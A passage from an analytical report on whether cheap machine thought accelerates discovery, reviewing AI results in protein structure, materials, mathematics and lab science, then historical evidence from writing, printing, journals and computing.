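Scannell attributes much of the improvement after 2010 to genetics. When a disease comes from a fault in one gene, researchers can identify patients who have the fault and build laboratory tests that reproduce it. The Century of Biology says that drugs with genetic evidence behind them are two to three times as likely to succeed. If this is right, cheap sequencing eventually helped, mainly where it gave researchers a better way to choose candidates. It has helped much less with common diseases, in which many genes each have a small effect.

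AI could work the same way. Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that start with good human data and use AI to extract more from it. He is scathing about those that choose whichever laboratory test is easiest to automate, because he thinks training AI on data from poor tests "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

### 200 million protein structures

AlphaFold is the best-studied case of a machine making a scientific product easy to produce. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In July 2021 DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, and it later expanded the free database to about 200 million.

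Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate at which researchers determine structures by experiment has hardly changed, though one might have expected experimental work to collapse.

Researchers changed how they worked out protein structures after AlphaFold. X-rays fired at a protein crystal produce a pattern of spots, but the pattern lacks some of the information needed to determine the structure. Researchers usually supply it by starting from the known structure of a similar protein, which was difficult for proteins with no solved relatives. According to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary of Hill and Stein's work, the use of starting templates for such proteins rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold. By the end of the period studied, more than half of these structures relied on a template derived from AlphaFold.

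The larger benefit may be to biologists who would never have determined a structure themselves. Before AlphaFold, only about 8% of the proteins in Swiss-Prot, a curated database, had an experimental structure. For most of the others, a researcher who wanted to know which part of a protein a drug might reach had little structural information to use.

Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research organisation, looked for wider effects of AlphaFold 2 in 5 million papers, patents and protein structures. According to Google DeepMind's (2025) summary of the results, researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and research linked to it is twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles as typical structural biology research.

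DeepMind commissioned and supported Innovation Growth Lab's study, although the lab describes its assessment as independent. Laboratories that adopted AlphaFold early may already have been unusually productive, which could explain why users submitted many more structures while Hill and Stein saw almost no change in the overall rate. Typical work is also an easy comparison for a famous breakthrough. When Innovation Growth Lab compared AlphaFold with other leading advances in structural biology, it judged the effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research to be only moderate and mixed.

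So far, AlphaFold has clearly changed how structural biologists work, but there is weaker evidence that it has led to more medicines. Five years is a short time in drug development, so a large effect on medicine could still come. But 200 million structures haven't produced anything like a proportional increase in biological knowledge, because researchers need to know more about a protein than its shape.

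### Predicted crystals and a robot chemist

DeepMind tried something similar for materials, looking for new crystals that could be useful in batteries, solar cells and electronics. Its system, GNoME, proposed arrangements of atoms and estimated their energy, and slower physics calculations then checked the promising ones. A crystal counted as stable if its calculated energy was low enough that it shouldn't break down into other known compounds. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Amil Merchant and colleagues reported 2.2 million predicted crystal structures, of which about 380,000 were the most stable.

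Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which is good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals. It is weaker evidence about the other 380,000, because chemists tend to make whichever compounds are easiest.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, reviewed DeepMind's predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Some were trivial variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements unsuitable for products. They thought DeepMind should have called its results a list of proposed compounds, because a compound is a material only if it has some use. In this report's terms, DeepMind had generated candidates and partly verified them, but had made few discoveries.

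Nathan Szymanski and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory automated the making and testing too. In their A-Lab, robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and X-ray the products. Software interprets the X-ray patterns and, if a recipe fails, suggests another. The team reported in 2023 that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The targets came mainly from the Materials Project, a public database, and the team checked them against DeepMind's data, so the experiment did not test GNoME's whole list.

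In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman and colleagues went through the A-Lab's products one by one and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. Their main criticisms were that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable and that some of its fits were so poor that an experienced chemist would have rejected them.

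The other problem was that the predictions assigned each element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In reality, similar elements often share the same positions at random, and the disordered result may be a compound that chemists already know. Leeman and colleagues thought this was likely for two thirds of the claimed successes. In those cases, the robot may have made a known compound and recorded it as the predicted new crystal.

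Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. His defence is fair for the robotics, since the A-Lab did run experiments around the clock with little help. It doesn't support the count of new compounds, which depended on the X-ray analysis.

In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright recommends building automated checks into AI-driven science so that testing can keep up with ideas. The A-Lab had such a check, which caused much of the trouble. If an automated check is consistently biased, it will approve mistakes as fast as the robots make them.

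### Why the proteins helped more

AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins that already exist in cells. Researchers had spent whole careers trying to learn those shapes, so an accurate prediction was useful immediately. GNoME predicted crystals that might exist, and someone still has to make each one, check the result and find a use for it. Low energy is at best a rough guide to whether those steps will succeed. In terms of the selection arithmetic, GNoME added an enormous number of candidates, but its test had only a limited correlation with a material's usefulness.

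AlphaFold also had much better tests. Since 1994, structural biologists have run blind competitions in which teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published (*AlphaFold two years on*, 2024). DeepMind could therefore show how accurate its system was before anyone relied on it. When researchers later use a prediction as a template, their own X-ray data provide a further check, because a badly wrong template usually won't fit. No comparable competition showed in advance how often a predicted crystal could be made in a laboratory, or how often it would turn out to be a disordered version of a known material.

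## What machines have discovered so far

Language models have discovered far more in mathematics, where results are easiest to check, than in laboratory science, where checking is slowest. AI research falls in between.

Some mathematical claims are easy to check. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about when certain formulas can be run backwards. He said that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had found it. Because the counterexample is explicit, other people can check it by doing the algebra themselves. But Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems call for a proof of a general statement, which can't be checked by plugging in values.

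For those problems, mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small trusted program can check every step of a proof written in Lean.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Some are central to their fields, while others are obscure and turned out to be easy once somebody tried them. AI systems had solved a number of Erdős's problems by the summer of 2026, but it was hard to tell how impressive this was. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not".

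Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, responded by fixing the list of problems in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He wanted the most interesting and difficult ones, whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each problem in Lean, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access.

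Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that four of the five models solved nothing. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, and the total rose to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
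| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The successful attempts cost at most $5,400, so more than 97% of the money was spent on failures. A program rejected the failures, so nobody had to pay a mathematician to read them.

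Repeated attempts helped less than one might expect. Astra solved two problems every time and none of the other 63 in a total of 172 attempts. If each attempt were like a new researcher trying a different approach, the successes should have been more scattered. This is some evidence that copies of one model share blind spots, although Astra made only two to five attempts at most of the unsolved problems.

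A better model seems to have helped much more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved as of 29 October. That total includes any solution, human or machine, but OpenAI solved many of them at once in October with a newer, unreleased model.

Epoch's scores may also understate what Astra could do, since a model might find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the Lean version. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the unit distance conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof depended on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean.

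### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the newer model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service.

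That is about one published group for every 11 problems. It isn't quite a success rate, because OpenAI published only what it judged significant and a group can cover more than one problem. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wants the company to also release the problems the model failed to solve.

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics manuscripts have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some of the results without a Lean proof may be wrong.

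OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a misplaced plus or minus sign invalidated an argument in one and the other two relied on it, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but they include only the faults found so far. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious.

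The manuscripts include claims that would be famous if they were correct. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to some problems, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians hadn't confirmed either result when OpenAI released the manuscripts.

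People cared about at least some of the problems before the model solved them. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, found that the collection included 16 problems he had worked on for years. He wept, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*.

### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's most famous claim came a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow obeying them could break down. The question is one of seven "Millennium Prize" problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that a flow can break down in a finite time, with a version in Lean.

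About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours putting the result into Lean. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens. As a crude comparison, that is about 1,100 years of work for one researcher, at Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens per working day.

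OpenAI's researchers also helped by passing ideas between groups of agents. The company began the work after hearing a rumour that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. The two men accused OpenAI of obtaining their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. The dispute affects who should get credit and how much of the proof we should attribute to the machine.

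Outside checking has been encouraging but incomplete. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Institute has called the problem "apparently" solved and says the proof still needs review.

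### The shortage of Balabans

On 26 October OpenAI announced a result related to another Millennium problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory. The theory underlies physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. Mathematicians want a proof that it is well defined, or "exists", and a proof that it allows no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved existence.

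The company asked five outside physicists to assess the proof, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, addressed the right problem. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI hadn't published.

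Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, thinks the announcement was misleading. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes this weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties. If he's right, the Lean code could be free of errors and still not prove what the prize requires.

Even so, the result is evidence about what cheap machine thought could do. The proof builds on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, said the only obvious obstacle to Balaban's programme was that it was very complicated. According to Mint, he thinks ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. On this view, the work mainly lacked expert labour, which cheap machine thought would supply. Witten doesn't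 expect the rest of the problem to be solved the same way, because nobody has done the equivalent of Balaban's work on it.

### What the proof checker doesn't check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement as written, but somebody still has to decide whether it says what mathematicians meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system worked through 353 of Erdős's problems in Lean and settled nine statements. One of the nine used the word "density", which has several meanings. The system disproved the claim on one reading and proved it on another, and a third reading is still open.

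By the end of November, the main claims stood roughly like this:

| Claim | Formal proof | Checks outside the developer | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's five Erdős problems | All five | Epoch ran the attempts and the proof checker | How new the ideas are |
| The 722 manuscripts | About 42% of main results | Piecemeal, by individual mathematicians | Errors in the unformalised results; three manuscripts withdrawn |
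| Navier–Stokes | Yes | Hansen's team examined the Lean code | The paper and the code differ; the Clay Institute awaits review |
| Yang–Mills existence | Yes | Five physicists, chosen by OpenAI | Whether it answers the prize question; the written proof is unpublished |

People have to check the results that don't have a formal proof. First Proof, a project that sets research problems for AI systems, needed 30 expert referees to grade 39 submissions in its second round. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 550 referees. Many of the papers are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, was less critical of the ones he looked at, which he thought cited other people's work better.

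Machines aren't yet dependable referees either. Melissa Lee of Monash University asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about one of the headline results. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that the model dismissed the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This is very weak evidence that the result is wrong, since the older model may have failed to follow the proof.

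Mathematicians may learn less when a machine solves a problem for them. Tao thinks the effort of solving a problem teaches mathematicians a great deal, and he compared AI solutions to "machines that can lift weights for you at the gym", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To "Millennium Prize Math Problem" In Just 88 Hours* (2026). A proof that nobody understands still shows that a statement is true, but it contributes less to the next proof than one that introduces a method people can use.

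That may matter less if machines also do the next proof, or if they get good at explaining. Woit says that within hours of the Yang–Mills code being released, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of it. It isn't yet clear how good those explanations are.

### Research ideas before and after testing

In AI research, no program can certify that a result is correct and interesting, but an experiment can at least show whether a proposed method works. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University studied machine-written ideas before and after such experiments.

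*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) asked 49 researchers in language processing to write one project proposal each. A system built on a language model wrote proposals on the same topics. Another program put all the proposals into a similar style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing which ones the machine had written. On a scale from 1 to 10, the machine's proposals averaged 5.6 for novelty, compared with 4.8 for the humans'.

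The human writers weren't at their best, since most thought of their idea after joining the study. The average score also doesn't reflect how repetitive the machine's ideas were. The system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct.

For the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. They assigned the ideas at random, 24 from the machine and 19 from people. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind.

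The scores of the machine's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The human ideas ended up scoring higher on several of these measures. So the reviewers had been too generous to the machine's ideas when they had seen only the proposals. Finding this out took more than 4,300 hours of skilled work, while the machine could have written thousands more proposals in an afternoon.

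The models in those studies are now old. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used much better ones and let them do the experiments as well. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

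Two papers are a small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. But the failure is informative because the agents could write and run code to test their ideas, and their results still didn't persuade experts in the subject. Experiments that are easy to run are only useful to a researcher who picks the right ones and notices when the results don't support the conclusion.

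### In the laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The *New York Times* then ran the headline "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?" A research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group's account is right, Claude may still have contributed something, but the case is little evidence of what a model could find without years of someone else's laboratory work. To settle the matter, we would need to know what the researchers told Claude and what it told them that they didn't already know.

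A similar problem came up with Google's Co-Scientist in 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade studying pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria. They had found, but not yet published, that these pieces travel by picking up tails from different viruses. In *AI mirrors experimental science* (2025), they describe asking Co-Scientist how the pieces spread. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was the one they had already confirmed.

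This is an impressive guess, but the system had access to an earlier paper by the same group that already described the DNA taking tails from viruses. Comparing two days with ten years is also misleading, because the ten years included finding the question and doing the experiments. Without those experiments, nobody would have known that the top-ranked hypothesis was correct.

FutureHouse, a research non-profit, developed a system called Robin. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) used it to seek treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in old age. Robin read the literature and suggested drugs and a way to test them on retinal cells. People ran the experiments, Robin analysed the data, and the process started again. This process led to ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan, which made the cells better at clearing debris.

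The whole project took about two and a half months, so the system seems to have made this kind of search faster. But the drug it found works on cells in a dish, and Scannell and Bosley's simulations show that such a result may be worth little if tests on cells poorly predict effects in patients.

### More papers, and weaker signals of quality

Most researchers who use language models use them to write. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, looked at about two million papers posted online before peer review. They used the wording of the abstracts to estimate when each author started writing with a language model. Authors who started using one went on to post about 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the field.

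Some of that increase may be good for science, since the gains were largest for researchers who probably don't speak English as a first language. People who take up a new tool may also have been about to publish more anyway. But Kusumegi and colleagues also found that more sophisticated prose went with a better chance of journal publication in papers written without a model, and a worse chance in papers written with one. Editors and readers are losing the writing as a rough guide to the work behind it while the number of papers rises.

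The effect on quality is clearest where the data are free and the method is formulaic. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, counted papers that use a large American health survey to link a single factor to a single disease. They found an average of four a year between 2014 and 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. When they re-examined 28 such papers on depression, fewer than half of the links remained statistically significant after a standard correction for testing many possibilities. They suspected that AI tools had contributed to the surge but couldn't show how much.

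This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor feared, though a flood of weak papers can coexist with the same number of good ones.

### Does checking set the pace?

The overall pattern fits the claim that verification limits discovery. Language models have produced hundreds of plausible results in mathematics, where much of the checking is automatic. They have a mixed record in AI research and only a few tentative findings in the laboratory. Within mathematics, results with a formal proof have fared better than those without, which still await referees who may never review them.

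But the Erdős problems don't fit this explanation well. Checking a proof took almost no effort, and Astra still failed on 63 of the 68. The limit was plainly its ability to find one. When OpenAI had a better model, it solved many more of the problems within weeks, although the checking hadn't changed. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also had tests but didn't use them well. In both cases, better thought would have helped more than a better test.

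The pattern could also have a different cause. Mathematics needs no equipment, and its problems are stated precisely, so they are easy to put into a prompt. Developers can also train models on proofs that a program has checked, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof. Easy checking would then matter mainly because it makes models better at generating proofs, and only secondarily because it sorts good proofs from bad ones. If so, models might remain weak in biology even if someone tested all their ideas.

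Checking is also getting faster, at least in mathematics. Translating the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean took 17 hours, a fifth of the time it took to find the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly series on AI and mathematics, reported in November that automatic translation into formal proofs was changing the field. If this continues, OpenAI's backlog of unchecked manuscripts could shrink quickly, but five-year drug trials have not sped up in a comparable way.

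The slowest step in discovery depends on the field, and it can change. In mathematics it was finding proofs, but with the best models it is shifting to understanding proofs and deciding which ones matter. In medicine it is still testing, so a better model would mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested unless it also found a faster way to test them.

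## What writing, printing and computing did to the growth of knowledge

Writing, printing, computers and the internet each made one part of thinking much easier, so their history is some evidence on whether making thought easier speeds up progress permanently or only for a while. Populations, incomes and schooling were changing too, which makes the effects of each technology hard to isolate. Researchers also can't measure knowledge directly, so they use proxies such as books, papers, city growth and productivity.

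### Storing what people knew

Scribes in southern Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC, mostly to keep accounts. Writing made it easy to store information outside human memory. It's impossible to measure how much effort this saved, since nobody could have memorised a ledger with ten thousand entries.

Written records can reveal changes that are hard to detect in one lifetime. Around 130 BC, the Greek astronomer Hipparchus compared his own measurement of the star Spica with one that Timocharis had made about 150 years earlier, and found that its position relative to the equinox had shifted by about two degrees. The shift, now called precession, is about one degree every 72 years. An astronomer with a 40-year career would see only about half a degree of it, which the instruments of the time could hardly detect. Hipparchus therefore relied on a careful measurement that Timocharis had recorded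 before anyone knew it could be used this way.

More than two thousand years passed between the first writing and the first science that built on long series of observations, although Babylonian astronomers had by then been keeping systematic records for several centuries.

One likely reason is that copying remained expensive after the invention of writing. Archimedes' treatise the *Method* anticipated parts of calculus, but its text survives in only one known manuscript, which a medieval scribe scraped clean and reused for prayers. By the time a scholar recognised it in 1906, other people had invented calculus without it.

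### Copying became cheap

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) reports that the price of books fell by two-thirds over the next fifty years. The labour needed to make a copy fell much further, by a factor of about 341 according to one estimate quoted in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*.

We would expect a weak link to produce the gap between those two figures. If copying made up two-thirds of a book's price and then became free, the price would fall by two-thirds. Even a perfect press couldn't lower it much more, because buyers would still pay for paper, binding and transport. Dutch book prices fit this pattern fairly well, since they took the next three centuries to halve again.

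Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, estimated how many books Western Europe produced between the sixth and eighteenth centuries. They found that output grew by about 1% a year on average, and thought lower prices and higher literacy probably explained the increase after 1450. Our World in Data quotes their estimate that about 3 million books were produced in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century. Output in 1550 was therefore more than a hundred times the fourteenth-century annual average.

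These figures are rough. Buringh and Van Zanden estimated the number of manuscripts from a sample of surviving copies, which they corrected for gaps. They estimated the number of printed books by multiplying the number of titles by an estimated print run, without allowing for lost titles.

AI Impacts fitted separate trends to book output before and after the arrival of printing. The doubling time fell from 104 years to 43, so annual growth rose from about 0.7% to 1.6%. Since the second trend runs to 1800, the increase looks lasting. But this is growth in the number of books, many of which were reprints or prayer books, and some of the increase may reflect the gradual spread of presses and literacy.

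### Cities with a press

Dittmar looked for an economic effect of printing by comparing European cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that didn't. The two groups had grown at about the same rate in the century before. Extra growth between 1500 and 1600 left the cities with a press about 21% larger than they would have been without one.

Printers might have picked cities that were about to prosper anyway. To account for this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz, where most early printers had learned their trade from Gutenberg or his associates. Cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early, but they hadn't grown faster before printing and were no more likely to have a university. When he used only the differences in adoption that distance from Mainz could explain, he found a larger effect, of nearly 80%. Distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg had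 no significant effect.

The 80% figure is very uncertain. Given its standard error, the true effect could be anything from about a 2% increase to a threefold increase. I am more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size.

The gains were also concentrated in ports. Inland cities with a press grew only slightly faster than those without one, and the difference could have been due to chance. Dittmar suggests that this is because presses printed hundreds of manuals teaching merchants to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep accounts, and that these skills paid best where people traded over long distances. Only 16 of the ports in that comparison had an early press, so a few unusual cities could have influenced the result.

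Most of the advantage came in the first century. Dittmar's estimates imply that cities that adopted printing early were 21% larger by 1600, 30% larger by 1700 and 35% larger by 1800. The set of cities differs slightly across the three dates. This looks more like a one-off gain than permanently faster growth, although other cities were also getting presses by then, which would narrow the gap.

City size isn't a measure of knowledge, and the people who moved to printing cities came from other places. Dittmar reports that economists have found no effect of printing on productivity or income per person in whole economies.

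### Why science took longer

Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543, almost a century after Gutenberg's press, and the first scientific journals appeared in 1665. Printing may have helped bring about both, but it didn't do so quickly.

In 1563 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, then a teenager, watched Jupiter and Saturn pass close together. He compared the date with the predictions in printed tables and found that the old tables were wrong by about a month and the newer ones, based on Copernicus, by several days. A student in 1400 would have been lucky to own one such set of tables. Printing helped Brahe see that both sets were wrong, but improving on them required new measurements. He spent decades measuring the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler used those measurements to work out that Mars moves in an ellipse.

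Printing also did not spread knowledge that people kept secret. The hardest part of Gutenberg's invention was casting metal type, which required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony. Printers treated the method as a trade secret, and according to Dittmar, the first known published instructions date from 1540, ninety years after the invention.

### Journals and the growth of the literature

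Scientific journals made it cheaper to share a single result, because a researcher no longer had to write a book or send dozens of letters. Nobody has a good estimate of the saving, but the growth of the literature is well documented. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases and found that the total number of publications has grown by an average of 4.1% a year, doubling about every 17 years. Growth was faster in some periods than in others:

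| Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| Since 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The growth rate was highest in the nineteenth century. If cheaper communication and calculation had kept raising it, it should have climbed from one period to the next. Bornmann and colleagues connect the changes in the rate to industrialisation, economic crises and the two world wars. Their model also has a single growth rate for the whole period since 1952, which includes the arrival of computers in research, email and the web.

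These figures could hide a modest recent acceleration. Bornmann and colleagues count all publications up to each year, and that total responds slowly when the annual number changes. The early data are also sparse, and the researchers filled in estimates for years that a database doesn't cover.

### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Papers are also a poor measure of knowledge if the average paper contributes less than it used to. The decline in disruptiveness that Narayanan and Kapoor cite comes from a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk. They used this index:

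disruptiveness = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only its references. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. The score is 1 if all the later papers cite only the paper, and −1 if they all cite both.

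Park and colleagues found that the average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. Holst and colleagues objected to missing reference lists because, if a database has no references for a paper, j and k are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Missing lists are more common for old papers, so they make the past look more disruptive than it was.

Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised a different problem. Reference lists have become longer, and an author who cites 50 papers is more likely to include something older than one who cites 15. This moves papers from i to j and lowers the score, even if science hasn't changed.

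Park, Leahey and Funk replied to Holst and colleagues in 2025. They argued that their critics' data contain far more papers without references than their own data do, and that scores in the critics' data still fall significantly after allowing for those papers. The reply makes it harder to dismiss the whole decline as an error, but it doesn't establish that the original figure of more than 90% was right, and I wouldn't put much weight on that figure.

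The 2023 paper also found, in a less quoted result, that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the literature grew. At the growth rate that Bornmann and colleagues estimate, the literature became about 26 times larger between 1952 and 2018. If the index is a fair measure, science has needed many times as many papers to produce the same number of new directions, which fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas are getting harder to find.

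### A trillion clerks for every worker

Before 1945, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. Electronic computers made that work almost free. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared people and machines by how fast they could do standard calculations. He found that the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion from manual calculation in 1850 to the computers of 2006.

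Nearly all of the growth in computing power came after 1945. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were only about ten times as good as a skilled clerk. After the war, the amount of calculation a dollar could buy rose about 90-fold every decade. Nordhaus estimates that by 2005 the United States had about a trillion times as much computing power per hour worked as one person could supply by hand.

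Cheap calculation was slow to affect the economy. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, to about 3% a year, but fell back after about ten years.

According to Nordhaus, the benefit was so much smaller than the fall in price partly because people do their most valuable calculations first. As calculation gets cheaper, they also do less valuable ones, so the value of an extra calculation falls along with its price.

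Second, computers were a tiny part of the economy. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. If all of it improved at 45% a year, the continuously compounded rate that gives 90-fold a decade, and capital earned a third of national income, the improvement would have added about 0.015 percentage points to annual growth in 1945 and about 0.35 points in 2000. The contribution in 2000 would have been more than twenty times as large because people had bought more computers.

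Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation kept falling at its old pace until the mid-2010s, about ten years after productivity growth had slowed. Slower progress in computing therefore doesn't fit the dates as an explanation for weak growth after the mid-2000s.

### What computers did for weather forecasts

Computing completely changed some sciences. Nordhaus lists climate prediction, astrophysics, plasma physics, computational biology and earthquake modelling among the main uses of supercomputers. Researchers in these fields often know the equations but can't solve them by hand.

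Weather forecasting is a good example because forecasts can be tested so quickly. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson published a six-hour forecast that had taken him weeks to calculate and was badly wrong. In 1950 a team using ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, calculated a 24-hour forecast in about 24 hours. Forecasters have since been able to check their forecasts against the actual weather every day.

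Peter Bauer and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2015 that weather forecasts three to ten days ahead had been steadily gaining about one day of useful range per decade. Calculation became about 90 times cheaper each decade, so each 90-fold drop in price came with roughly one extra day of forecast. Part of that gain came from satellites and better methods, so the return to calculation alone was even lower. The return is low mainly because small errors in a forecast grow quickly, so each additional day requires much more accurate starting measurements as well as more computing.

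### Researchers on a network

The internet's effect is hard to isolate because almost everybody adopted it within a few years. In 2008, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb instead studied BITNET, an early network that American universities joined at different times in the 1980s. They used papers in seven engineering journals to compare how often pairs of universities collaborated before and after both had joined. A connection made a pair about 40% more likely to collaborate. Middle-ranking universities benefited most, especially when they worked with a leading university nearby.

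This is good evidence that cheap communication let more people take part in advanced research. It doesn't show that the research as a whole progressed faster, because an engineer who starts a project with a new colleague may drop one with an old colleague.

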